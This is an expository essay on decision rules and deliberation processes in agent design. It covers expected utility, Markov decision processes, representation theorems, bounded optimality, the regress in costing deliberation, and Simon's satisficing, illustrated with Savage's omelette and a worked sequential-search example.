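# Process-based models of practical deliberation and optimal decision rules in agent design

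## Decision rules and deliberation processes

Decision theory studies which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. The agent can be a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Most of the theory concerns decision rules, which are functions from options, beliefs and values to the option the agent should choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility, a kind of weighted average.

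A decision rule specifies what an agent should choose, but not how the agent arrives at the choice. Two shopping programs might buy the same laptop every time, one after scoring the whole catalogue and the other after looking at five laptops. By the rule's standard, they are equally good. A process model also specifies the agent's deliberation, which includes how it finds options, what information it uses to compare them, and when it stops looking. Designers of artificial agents have to consider these steps because a program runs on a particular machine and must finish in finite time. It is less clear whether a good process model should replace the optimal rule as the standard for an agent or only help the agent approximate what the rule prescribes.

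### Savage's omelette

The statistician Leonard Savage explained his version of the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) with a problem about an omelette, which is the book's only example according to Jeffrey's *Savage's Omelet*. Five good eggs are already in a bowl. A sixth, possibly rotten, lies unbroken beside it, and the cook must either use it in the omelette or waste it. Savage allows three acts: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer and inspect it, or throw it away unbroken.

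The acts are the cook's options. Whether the egg is good or rotten is a state of the world, which the cook does not control. Each combination of act and state produces an outcome, and the utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the cook values it. Suppose the utilities are the numbers in brackets:

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
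| Break into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (7.5) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

If the egg is good with probability 0.8, the three acts score as follows:

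- Bowl: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0
- Saucer: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6
- Throw away: 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.6

So the cook should break the egg into the saucer. This answer is fairly robust, because breaking the egg into the bowl is best only if the probability that it is good is above 0.875, and throwing it away is best only if that probability is below 0.4.

### What the cook needs before calculating

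To do this sum, the cook needed a list of acts, a set of numbers and enough time. Savage granted that limiting the cook to three acts oversimplified the problem, though perhaps not by much. A real cook could also float the egg in water to see whether it is stale, or ask someone when it was bought.

The numbers matter just as much. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* uses the same example with only two acts, using the same bowl or a new one. The same bowl has a utility of 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is bad, while a new bowl has utilities of 4 and 3. The probability that the egg is good is again 0.8, so both acts have an expected utility of 3.8 and the rule no longer favours either. The notes also point out that the table omits much that the cook may care about, such as what else is in the fridge, whether the washing-up liquid is running out, and whether a roommate will end up doing the dishes.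 A simplified problem like this is called a "small world", and a "grand world" is one detailed enough to include everything the agent cares about.

The cook can do three short sums in almost no time, but Savage saw that the calculations are not always so quick. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes, he imagines a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could take such costs into account. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

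In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher and logician Richmond Thomason (2016) treats the omelette as a case where the reasoning reduces to calculating an expected utility, and says that most practical reasoning is different. One of his examples is ordering a meal. Even a moderately sized menu and wine list allow more than 400,000 combinations of food and drink. Diners don't compare them all, and may not even have a complete ranking of them. People typically pick something reasonably good by a quick rule of thumb, then think of a few alternatives and weigh the trade-offs. Some dither, but many easily reach a choice they are confident is satisfactory.

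In another example, a man decides to visit his stockbroker in person for the first time. He takes the bus, finds the building, walks in, and sees that the office is on the 22nd floor. He strongly dislikes elevators and has little energy that day, so he reconsiders his plan. The difficulty here is an unforeseen fact rather than the number of options. A utility table drawn up at the bus stop would probably have had no column for a high floor, because the possibility had not occurred to him. By the time it does, he is halfway through his plan. He has to notice that the new fact bears on the plan, and then think of something else to do, such as climbing the stairs or telephoning from the lobby.

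Thomason describes a factory scheduler who has to meet order dates, shorten the time that work spends in process, keep the machines busy and avoid disrupting the shop floor. Sales staff and production managers weight these aims differently, and Thomason doubts that anyone can reconcile them in a single coherent utility function. He thinks any general account of practical reasoning has to include calculation, but he objects that economists tend to assume the problem has already been framed and say little about the reasoning that frames it.

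### Choices in sequence

Using the saucer also involves a second decision. After breaking the egg into it, the cook looks at the egg and either tips it into the bowl or throws it out. The standard model for sequential choices like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) for taking that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.

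A policy is a complete mapping from states to actions. "Break the egg into the saucer, keep it if it is good and bin it if it is rotten" is most of a policy, but a complete one also names an action for states the cook never expects to reach, such as having a rotten egg already in the bowl. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V of a state under an optimal policy satisfies this equation:

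V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next state. The definition of an optimal policy does not depend on the algorithms used to solve this equation, so an agent that looked up its actions in a table supplied by someone else would be as optimal as one that worked out the same actions itself. An MDP also requires its states to be specified in advance. For the man in the lobby to have an optimal policy, the model would need to include a state in which the office is on the 22nd floor, along with the actions open to him in that state.

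### Representation theorems

The utilities in the omelette were simply assumed. Decision theorists usually defend the practice of assigning such numbers with a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the classic version in 1944. It concerns prospects, which are lists of consequences with known probabilities, such as an even chance of winning €20 or losing €10. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality sets out three axioms:

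- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects (completeness), and if it ranks P at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R (transitivity).
- The Archimedean axiom: if Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if P is at least as good as Q, then mixing each of them with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not reverse the ranking.

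If an agent's preferences satisfy all three, there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks P at least as high as Q exactly when P has at least as high an expected utility. The agent can therefore be treated as an expected utility maximiser, and its preferences fix the utilities up to the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. In Savage's theorem, preferences among acts fix the agent's probabilities as well.

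The theorem relates preferences to numbers and does not describe what happens inside the agent. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* states that rational agents only act as if they maximise expected utility. They need not calculate it or even have the concept.

Many decision theorists take such theorems to characterise what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify the requirement that an agent maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that the theorems can do neither. Completeness is also a problem, because it requires the diner with 400,000 possible meals to be able to compare every pair of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement is more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. Mathematicians have worked out systems that do without it.

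### Substantive and procedural rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Herbert Simon distinguishes the quality of an agent's choice from the quality of the process that led to it. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals under given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation.

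Simon illustrates the difference between substantive and procedural rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. Once someone has listed the foods with their prices and contents, there is a single substantively rational answer, which depends on nothing about the person except the goal. The procedural question is how to find that answer and how much computation different methods take. Good methods exist for the diet problem, but in others, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, checking every possibility quickly becomes infeasible, and the useful theory is about efficient ways to find good routes.

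Apart from catalogues of openings, chess books give procedural advice, such as how to spot the important features of a position and how to select plausible moves for closer study. The research Simon cites found that expert players seldom examine as many as 100 branches before moving, and that they stop searching when they find a move that is good enough, a strategy Simon called satisficing.

He also recounts that after the Second World War, several large American corporations invited small groups of economists to observe them for a month or more. The economists found that managers didn't need to be told to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue, the textbook condition for maximum profit. The managers lacked a procedure for finding out, say, how much extra revenue their advertising brought in. The textbook condition was correct, but it helped only to the extent that someone could devise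 a way to apply it.

### Three uses of decision theory

Whether decision theory's lack of a procedure counts against it depends on what the theory is for. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, notes that decision makers use the theory to guide their own actions, while theorists use it to assess decision makers and to predict and explain what they do.

The entry *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way of judging the results of decision procedures, not as a decision procedure itself. Used this way, the theory does not compete with process models. An engineer can build an agent that runs on rules of thumb and then use expected utility to measure how well it does.

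Using a decision rule to guide an agent is more demanding than using it to evaluate results, because the agent has to supply every input and carry out the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality draws an analogy with arithmetic. Peano's axioms, which derive the natural numbers from the idea of one number following another, are the standard for correct arithmetic, but nobody would use them to teach children to add, because a teaching method has to suit what the pupils can do. Similarly, "maximise expected utility" may not be the best advice for a limited agent, even if expected utility is the right measure of how the advice turned out.

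A theory that describes choices from the outside is judged by how well it fits the choices people make. Simon reports that in laboratory experiments most people follow the theory when the gambles are simple and transparent enough, but that small departures from that simplicity break the pattern. In one set of experiments, people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% Xs and 30% Os. Always guessing X would have been right 70% of the time. Instead, people looked for a pattern and guessed X about as often as it appeared, which made them right only 58% of the time. Results like this are evidence against the theory as a description of people, but not as a standard, because judging 58% to be a worse score than 70% relies on that standard.

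The philosopher Philip Pettit has asked whether decision theory leaves any room for deliberation. Representation theorems start with the agent's preferences among acts and derive utilities from them. An agent with a complete set of such preferences already knows which act it prefers, so there seems to be nothing left to deliberate about. If the agent starts from probabilities and utilities instead, it only has to calculate expected utilities.

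One reply is that much of deliberation takes place before the preferences exist. Thomason describes a hiker who has forgotten her rain gear. She thinks it will rain and that she will get wet and stay wet unless she gives up and goes home. She would not like to stay wet or to give up, so at that point her reasoning has produced a conflict but no preference. She may decide that on the whole she would rather go home, or that she would rather carry on. Either preference is a result of the deliberation, so her preferences satisfy completeness only once she has finished deliberating. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, similarly concludes that in the standard theory, apart from the calculation itself, deliberation enters only in setting up the decision problem, before the theory applies.

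Some philosophers have built a different kind of deliberation into the theory. Skyrms (1992), in *Equilibria and the dynamics of rational deliberation*, models an agent that begins undecided, with some probability for each of its own acts. It calculates expected utilities, shifts probability towards the act that looks best, treats this new leaning as evidence about the world, and calculates again until the probabilities settle. Recalculating matters when the agent's leaning carries information, for example when a reliable predictor has decided whether to put money in a box by forecasting the agent's choice. The agent may end up certain of one act or remain in a stable state of indecision. Philosophers disagree about whether a deliberating agent can meaningfully assign probabilities to its own acts. The list of acts and the utilities of the outcomes stay fixed throughout, so Skyrms's process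 would not help the diner narrow down the menu or the man in the lobby think of the stairs.

### Rules and representations in agent design

Researchers in artificial intelligence have had to deal with both what an agent chooses and how it reaches that choice, and they have built several kinds of model. *How to decide what to do?* (Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre, 2004) compares four of them. Each has a set of alternatives and a way of representing information and the agent's motivations.

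| Approach | Information | Motivation | Alternatives | Centre of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical decision theory | Probabilities | Utilities | A small, predetermined set | Decision rule |
| Qualitative decision theory | Qualitative versions of probabilities | Qualitative versions of utilities | Decision variables | Decision rule |
| Knowledge-based systems | Knowledge | Goals | Logical formulas | Representations that drive the process |
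| BDI models | Beliefs | Desires | Branches of a tree of events through time | Representations that drive the process |

Qualitative decision theory keeps the general structure of classical decision theory but does not require exact numbers. For example, Boutilier's *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994) retains probabilities, utilities and actions but works with qualitative information about them, such as what is normally the case and what the agent prefers. A decision variable is something the agent can decide either way, such as whether to upgrade a computer system tonight.

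Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, define an optimal decision without using probabilities or utilities. Their agents have belief rules ("if I do this, that will follow") and desire rules ("in this situation, I want that"), with the desires ranked by priority. A desire is unreached if its condition holds but the thing desired does not come about. Decisions are compared by the desires they would leave unreached, with more weight given to the more important ones, and a decision is optimal if no other is better. Dastani and van der Torre also prove, in a result that resembles a representation theorem, that agents that minimise their unreached desires act as if they were maximising the goals they achieve.

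The theory still centres on a decision rule. Dastani and van der Torre say that their logic identifies the optimal decision but does not show how the agent can find it, and they note that a description with only a few rules can generate a huge set of possible decisions. Doing without numbers makes the agent easier to specify but does not give it a way to deliberate. For that, they turn to an older idea from artificial intelligence, in which the agent first generates goals and then makes decisions in light of them.

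Knowledge-based systems and BDI models start from the deliberation process rather than a decision rule. A knowledge-based system is a program that uses explicitly stored knowledge to pursue its goals. A BDI agent has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, where intentions are plans it has committed to. In both, according to Dastani and colleagues, the relations among these representations define an agent type, which constrains how the agent deliberates. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) makes this precise by defining an agent's type as the way it resolves conflicts among its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Suppose an agent intends to finish a report this afternoon and then acquires a desire to go swimming. It keeps writing if its intentions override its desires, and goes swimming if its desires override its intentions. A designer can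 choose between these two types without calculating which action would have the higher expected utility.

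## Why a limited agent cannot simply compute the best act

A designer who builds an agent around its beliefs, desires and intentions leaves the optimal rule out of the program. The obvious alternative is to put the rule in, by writing a program that calculates the expected utility of every option and takes the highest. The case against doing so has three premises:

1. To follow the rule, the agent has to list its options, assign probabilities and utilities to their outcomes, and compare the results.
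2. In realistic tasks this work takes so long that the situation has changed before the agent finishes.
3. The value of an act depends on when the agent does it.

If all three are true, a program that executes the rule does not perform the acts the rule selects. It usually does nothing while it calculates, then performs an act that suited an earlier situation. This argument is only about programs, so the rule could still be right about which act is best.

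### Listing the options

The omelette problem had three acts because Savage listed only three. The philosopher Igor Douven objects that standard decision theory takes the options as given, although searching for them is part of deliberating. Researchers who built medical expert systems met the same difficulty. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, first presented in 1987) divides reasoning under uncertainty into formulating the problem, working out what to believe, and choosing an act. The axioms of probability and utility cover only the last two. Nobody had a formal theory of problem formulation, so engineers often asked experts to list every relevant proposition.

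An agent may have too many possible plans to avoid the search by considering them all. If a robot has ten elementary movements and its plans are 20 movements long, there are 10^20 possible plans, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. The designer or the agent therefore has to decide which plans to leave out. The expected utility formula does not help with that decision unless someone evaluates the omitted plans too.

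### How long the calculation takes

If the options are known and the designer has modelled the task as an MDP, standard algorithms find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states, which computer scientists regard as manageable. But a situation described by n yes-or-no facts has 2^n possible states, so 30 facts give more than a billion states and 100 facts give about 10^30.

An MDP also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, the agent has only indirect evidence, such as a robot's noisy camera image, so the best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for such a problem is PSPACE-hard, even over a limited number of steps. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's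 size. Most computer scientists expect the hardest of these problems to take exponential time.

Even the probabilities can be hard to calculate. Horvitz discusses belief networks, which are diagrams with arrows between propositions whose probabilities depend on each other, such as a disease and its symptoms. In a multiply connected network, more than one path links some of the propositions. Calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Medical problems often call for multiply connected networks, so a diagnostic program may run out of time before it can compare treatments.

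These results are about the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every problem a designer might give it. But many belief networks have a simpler structure that allows fast calculation, and a modern computer can easily solve an MDP with a few thousand states.

### The right move, too late

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish two senses of "rational agent". A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given what it has perceived. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it started deliberating. Their example is a chess program that will choose the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long.

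They make the difference precise with an agent function f, which gives the agent's action at each moment as a function of everything it has perceived up to then. A program running on a machine M produces one such function. While the program is still thinking, the action may be to do nothing. The feasible functions are those that some program on that machine can produce:

Feasible(M) = { f : some program for M produces f }

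Feasibility is a stronger requirement than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible only if a program on this machine gives it at the right moment. The optimal agent function has the highest expected utility, V, in the environments E that the agent may face:

f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, E)

This definition leaves out the machine, so f_opt may not be feasible, and Russell and Subramanian say that quite frequently it isn't. In tournament chess, for example, a program could search every line of play to the end and choose the theoretically best move in each position, but it would ignore its clock. A player whose time runs out loses the game, so this program would not maximise its expected points, as an optimal player does.

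Their example of a mail sorter illustrates the third premise, about timing. The machine reads the address on each piece of mail and sends it to a bin. If it has neither sorted nor rejected a piece when the next one arrives, it jams, so identifying the correct bin a second too late is worthless. Other tasks have no deadline, but each minute of delay reduces the value of acting by a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is kept waiting. An act done at time t₂ is then worth c(t₂ − t₁) less than the same act done at t₁.

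The same reasoning applies to the omelette. Breaking the egg into a saucer had an expected utility of 8.6, against 8.0 for breaking it straight into the bowl. If each minute of delay lowers utility by 0.1, a cook who needs more than six minutes to calculate this would have done better to break the egg into the bowl immediately.

A calculatively rational program is a good design for tasks that can wait. In Simon's diet problem, the prices and nutrients will probably be the same tomorrow, so little is lost if the computer runs overnight. The argument applies where the calculation is long compared with the pace of events, as it usually is for a robot among people or a program in a live market.

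### Only a standard?

One reply is that the rule of maximizing expected utility is only a standard for judging results. The argument is compatible with using the rule that way, and in fact depends on it. Horvitz points out that when delay makes the outcome worse, an approximation or a rough heuristic can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. So a program that executes the rule can have lower expected utility than one that does not.

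The standard must be applied carefully, because the result depends on what the agent's act is compared with. Some economists argue that people do not pass up opportunities for gain, just as they do not leave a $20 bill lying on the pavement. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, the economist Conlisk replies with a case in which the bill is hidden in one of hundreds of cracks, and finding it requires working through a complicated set of clues. A passerby may sensibly walk on. An observer who compares this with the best possible act will record a $20 loss, although the passerby could not have collected the money without doing the reasoning.

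A designer who compares programs with f_opt has a similar problem. If no program can play tournament chess optimally, the comparison shows that they all fall short, but not which one to build. Russell and Subramanian keep V as the measure of how well an agent does, but maximize it only over the programs that the machine can run. The objection therefore successfully defends expected utility as a measure of results, but it does not supply the method of choosing that an agent needs.

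### Would an approximation do?

Perhaps the agent only has to find an act that is nearly as good as the best one. Chess programs look a limited distance ahead, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and play extremely well. Horvitz notes that the hardness result for belief networks concerns exact probabilities, and a doctor choosing a treatment rarely needs a probability accurate to four decimal places.

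Approximation can be intractable too. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating the probability of a proposition in a belief network, given some evidence, is NP-hard for any fixed margin of error below one half. A program could achieve a margin of one half by always answering 0.5.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved an even stronger result for planning under uncertainty in 1999. They showed that when an agent cannot fully observe its situation and there is no limit on the length of a plan, the question of whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. No algorithm can even reliably separate the problems where some plan is almost certain to work from those where every plan is almost certain to fail.

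These hardness results also describe worst cases, and approximations work well in many practical domains. One response is to stay inside such domains. Russell and Subramanian report that Levesque and Brachman suggested in 1987 that designers limit the environment's complexity until calculative and perfect rationality coincide, and that Doyle and Patil argued strongly against this in 1991. Limiting the environment suits a factory robot in a fenced-off cell better than an agent that must handle whatever situations arise.

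The larger difficulty with approximating the optimal act is that someone must still decide which facts the agent will ignore, how far ahead it will look and when it will stop. Horvitz reserves "approximation" for methods with a known margin of error and calls methods of uncertain performance "heuristics". A designer who uses a heuristic has to find out separately how far it falls short. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but say they have not proved, that a program designed to be right eventually may be a poor starting point, no matter how much a designer then speeds it up. An engineer who accepts approximation therefore needs a separate theory of the steps of deliberation.

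### Counting the cost of thinking

A more ambitious reply is to count the time and effort of thinking against the value of what the agent achieves. The agent would then think only for as long as doing so was worth the effort. The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality. It would deal with Savage's remote digit of π, since an agent that counted the effort of computing the digit would not compute it.

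Conlisk explains that adding the cost of deliberation to a decision problem leads to a regress. Let P be the original problem, and let F add the cost of deliberation to a problem, so that F(P) is the problem of how much effort to spend on P. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which F(P) leaves out. Adding that cost gives a third problem, F(F(P)), which leaves out the effort of solving it, and so on. F(P) is often more complicated than P, so it is hard to see why an agent that cannot solve P optimally should be able to solve F(P) optimally. Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act would lead to such an endless regress.

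Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991) formalizes the regress. In one of its examples, an agent can take $100 or an unknown prize, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number and knows what a prime is, so the answer follows from what it already knows, but it hasn't worked the answer out. Lipman represents this by letting the agent regard logically impossible states as possible, such as one in which a prime number has a factor other than 1 and itself. He models computation as ruling out such states.

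He builds up the agent's options in levels:

- D₀ contains the basic acts, which are taking the $100 and taking the prize. The states S₀ represent the agent's uncertainty about them.
- D₁ adds procedures for learning about S₀, such as testing whether the number is prime and then choosing. The agent may not know how long the test will take or whether its calculator can handle it. Further states, S₁, represent this new uncertainty.
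- D₂ adds procedures for learning about S₁ as well, such as first buying a book of algorithms. Whether the book is worth buying is uncertain too, and so the levels continue.

The regress would end at a fixed point, which is a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those same options. Combining all the finite levels does not generally produce one. For example, a procedure that investigates something new at every finite level, without ever stopping, is a way of learning about the uncertainty in the combination. But it isn't in any finite level, so it isn't in the combination either. Lipman therefore treats the combination as a new level and continues from there, numbering the levels with infinite numbers called transfinite ordinals. He proves that a long enough sequence of levels always reaches a fixed point, provided there is some bound, possibly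 infinite, on how much a single computation can reveal.

Lipman argues that at the fixed point, the agent has nothing left to do but take the option it perceives as best. An economist can therefore, without contradiction, model a limited agent as choosing its decision procedure optimally. "Optimally" means best according to the agent's own perceptions, which may be badly wrong.

Lipman acknowledges the theorem's limits. The proof shows that a fixed point exists but not how to construct it, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given rather than deriving them from the facts of the problem. The modeller, not the agent, goes through the sequence of levels. The theorem therefore shows that a certain kind of model is coherent, but it would not help an engineer decide whether a program should run the primality test.

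Critics doubt that a transfinite problem describes limited agents at all. Conlisk sees no reason to expect sequences like P, F(P), F(F(P)) to converge often, or to think that the limit would correspond to a problem anybody faces. According to *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the resources needed to solve each further problem rise rapidly while the benefit of the added detail soon shrinks, so a transfinite problem has little to do with an agent that is short of time.

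*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* also objects to the view that an act is rational whenever the best option at the fixed point leads to it. Its example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Experiments suggest that people notice the risk of error, so they do not seem to be failing to monitor their own thinking, yet something irrational has happened. The paper concludes that acts, deliberation and thinking about deliberation need separate assessments.

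Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, accepts that a regress can be harmless. For example, game theorists often assume without trouble that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on forever. A regress of decisions is harmless if the recommendation stops changing after some level, but Mongin gives a case where it never stops changing.

A firm's best output depends on the wage, so its optimal rule prescribes different outputs at different wages. The firm pays programmers that same wage to work out its output, and a rule costs more to implement the more different decisions it contains. Suppose the rule prescribes 500 units at today's wage. The firm would save money by replacing the whole rule with the instruction "produce 500 units". But the right instruction also depends on the wage, so matching instructions to wages requires another rule with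 several possible results. At the next level, the firm would replace that rule for the same reason. This regress converges only if the best output is the same at every wage. Mongin acknowledges that the result would be quite different if the wage did not affect the costs at every level.

A defender of optimisation can answer that every decision principle faces a regress, because applying any principle is a further decision. Mongin replies that some principles stop the regress easily. The firm could optimise up to a certain level and, above that, always accept the result from the level below. This routine may be inefficient, but its recommendations stop changing. Conlisk similarly advises economists to stop at F(P) as a practical compromise.

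Either way, someone has to decide when deliberation stops by some means other than optimising, such as experience with similar problems or an engineer's judgement. This is a limitation, but a less serious one than Savage feared. Taking account of the time and computation that thinking uses can still improve an agent, even if the agent does not calculate the best amount of thinking to spend on when to stop. Russell and Subramanian have the designer look for the best program for a given machine, which avoids posing the question again for each decision.

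### What cheaper computation changes

Much of the argument depends on how expensive calculation is, and AI has been getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

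The rate varies by task and over time. Prices fell only 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles. For any given score, the decline slows from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

Faster computers weaken the premise that the calculation takes too long. Some problems that were once out of reach for an agent with little computing power are now trivial. An ordinary laptop can test Lipman's 500-digit number in under a second, with a negligible chance of error.

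The gain is much smaller where the work grows exponentially. If each extra fact in the description of a situation doubles the work, a 13-fold yearly fall in cost allows fewer than four extra facts each year. The robot with ten elementary movements could make its plans about one movement longer each year. Even if the 13-fold rate applied to exhaustive search and never slowed, closing a 10^50-fold gap in chess would take about 45 years.

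In Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of a benchmark score has fallen six times faster than the price of computing power. Much of the saving must have come from sources other than cheaper computing, such as better models and competition between companies, and it probably does not apply to exhaustive search. The figures are mainly evidence that good answers have become cheap to find, which supports approximation more than executing the optimal rule.

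The premise about listing options is mostly unaffected. A multiple-choice exam prints the options under the question. A language model that needs little compute can also suggest options, and an agent that uses one will probably overlook fewer. But the agent still has to decide when to stop asking for more, and its list may still be incomplete.

An act's value still depends on when the agent does it, even when computation becomes cheaper. A calculation that costs a thousandth as much can take just as long, unless the agent can spend the savings on running parts of it in parallel. If the agent has competitors, they can buy the cheaper computation too, which may leave less time for each decision.

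Some obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power. No algorithm solves every case of the planning problem that Madani, Hanks and Condon studied. Expected utility theory also assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even an agent with unlimited computing resources cannot follow the advice to reject a claim that contradicts the evidence when the claim is complicated enough.

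## Satisficing and step-by-step plan improvement

An agent that cannot compare all its options needs another way to decide when to stop looking. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed that the agent decide beforehand what would be good enough, look at options one at a time, and take the first that qualifies. This is satisficing, a strategy Simon also saw in expert chess players. The philosopher John Pollock proposed that an agent that builds plans should keep one overall plan and go on improving it. Like satisficing, this does not require the agent to find the best option.

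### Simon's procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set an aspiration level, which is the lowest result the agent will count as satisfactory.
2. Examine an option and work out what could come of it.
3. If all its possible outcomes reach the aspiration level, take it and stop.
4. Otherwise, examine the next option. If satisfactory options prove hard to find, lower the level or look further afield. If they prove easy to find, raise the level.

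Simon's example is a man selling his house, who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replies to this objection that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often arrive one at a time and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

Satisficing saves a lot of work because the agent sorts outcomes into only two grades, needs no probabilities, and ignores every option after the first satisfactory one. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each player gave about 10^24 legal lines of play, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them because he was looking for a good move rather than the best one.

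How much computation satisficing saves depends on how common satisfactory options are. Simon acknowledges that his method simplifies chess only if a player can recognise enough of the winning positions as clearly won. A demanding aspiration level can make the problem as hard as optimising. For example, finding a route through many cities that is shorter than a given length is NP-hard, as is finding the shortest route.

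Satisficing also works for an agent with several aims that it cannot convert into a common unit. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three. Thomason's factory scheduler could do the same with order dates and idle machines, without deciding how many idle hours are worth one late order. Whether choices made this way fit some utility function is a separate question.

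After a failure, one agent may lower its aspirations, while a more persistent one keeps them and looks for new options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one of the permitted choices could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the permitted choices and tried to invent safer ones, which a program that can only rank the options it is given cannot do.

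### A search with known odds

Suppose an agent sees offers one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Seeing each offer costs 0.02. The agent accepts the first offer worth at least r.

An offer meets this threshold with probability 1 − r, so the agent sees 1/(1 − r) offers on average. The offer it accepts is worth (1 + r)/2 on average, halfway between r and 1. Its expected net value is therefore:

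V(r) = (1 + r)/2 − 0.02/(1 − r)

| Threshold | Expected offers seen | Average accepted offer | Search cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.800 | 0.05 | 0.750 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.800 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

To find the best threshold, imagine that the agent already holds an offer worth r. Another offer helps only if it is worth more than r. This happens with probability 1 − r, and the average improvement is then (1 − r)/2. The agent should keep looking until the expected improvement from one more offer equals its cost:

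(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02

The solution is r = 0.8. Setting the threshold too low loses less here than setting it too high by the same amount. A threshold of 0.6 loses 0.05, while one of 0.95 loses 0.225, even though it is closer to the best value. Experiments commonly find that people searching through options in sequence do use thresholds, but typically lower ones than would maximise expected value. This asymmetry makes that error look less serious.

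### Is satisficing just maximising with search costs?

The best rule in this example has the form of Simon's procedure, with an aspiration level of 0.8. Some economists conclude that satisficing is nothing new. On their view, a satisficer maximises expected utility minus the cost of search, and an option is "good enough" when further search would not raise expected utility net of that cost.

Simon anticipated this, and agreed that if an agent could measure both its payoffs and the cost of finding options, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he argued that agents do not generally know these costs, and often have no weights for comparing their different aims. The equation above used the cost of each offer and the full distribution of offers. In an appendix, Simon derived the house seller's best acceptance price for each day, and noted that the calculation needs almost complete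 information about the offers likely to arrive on all later days. A seller without this information can start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust the price up or down until he accepts an offer.

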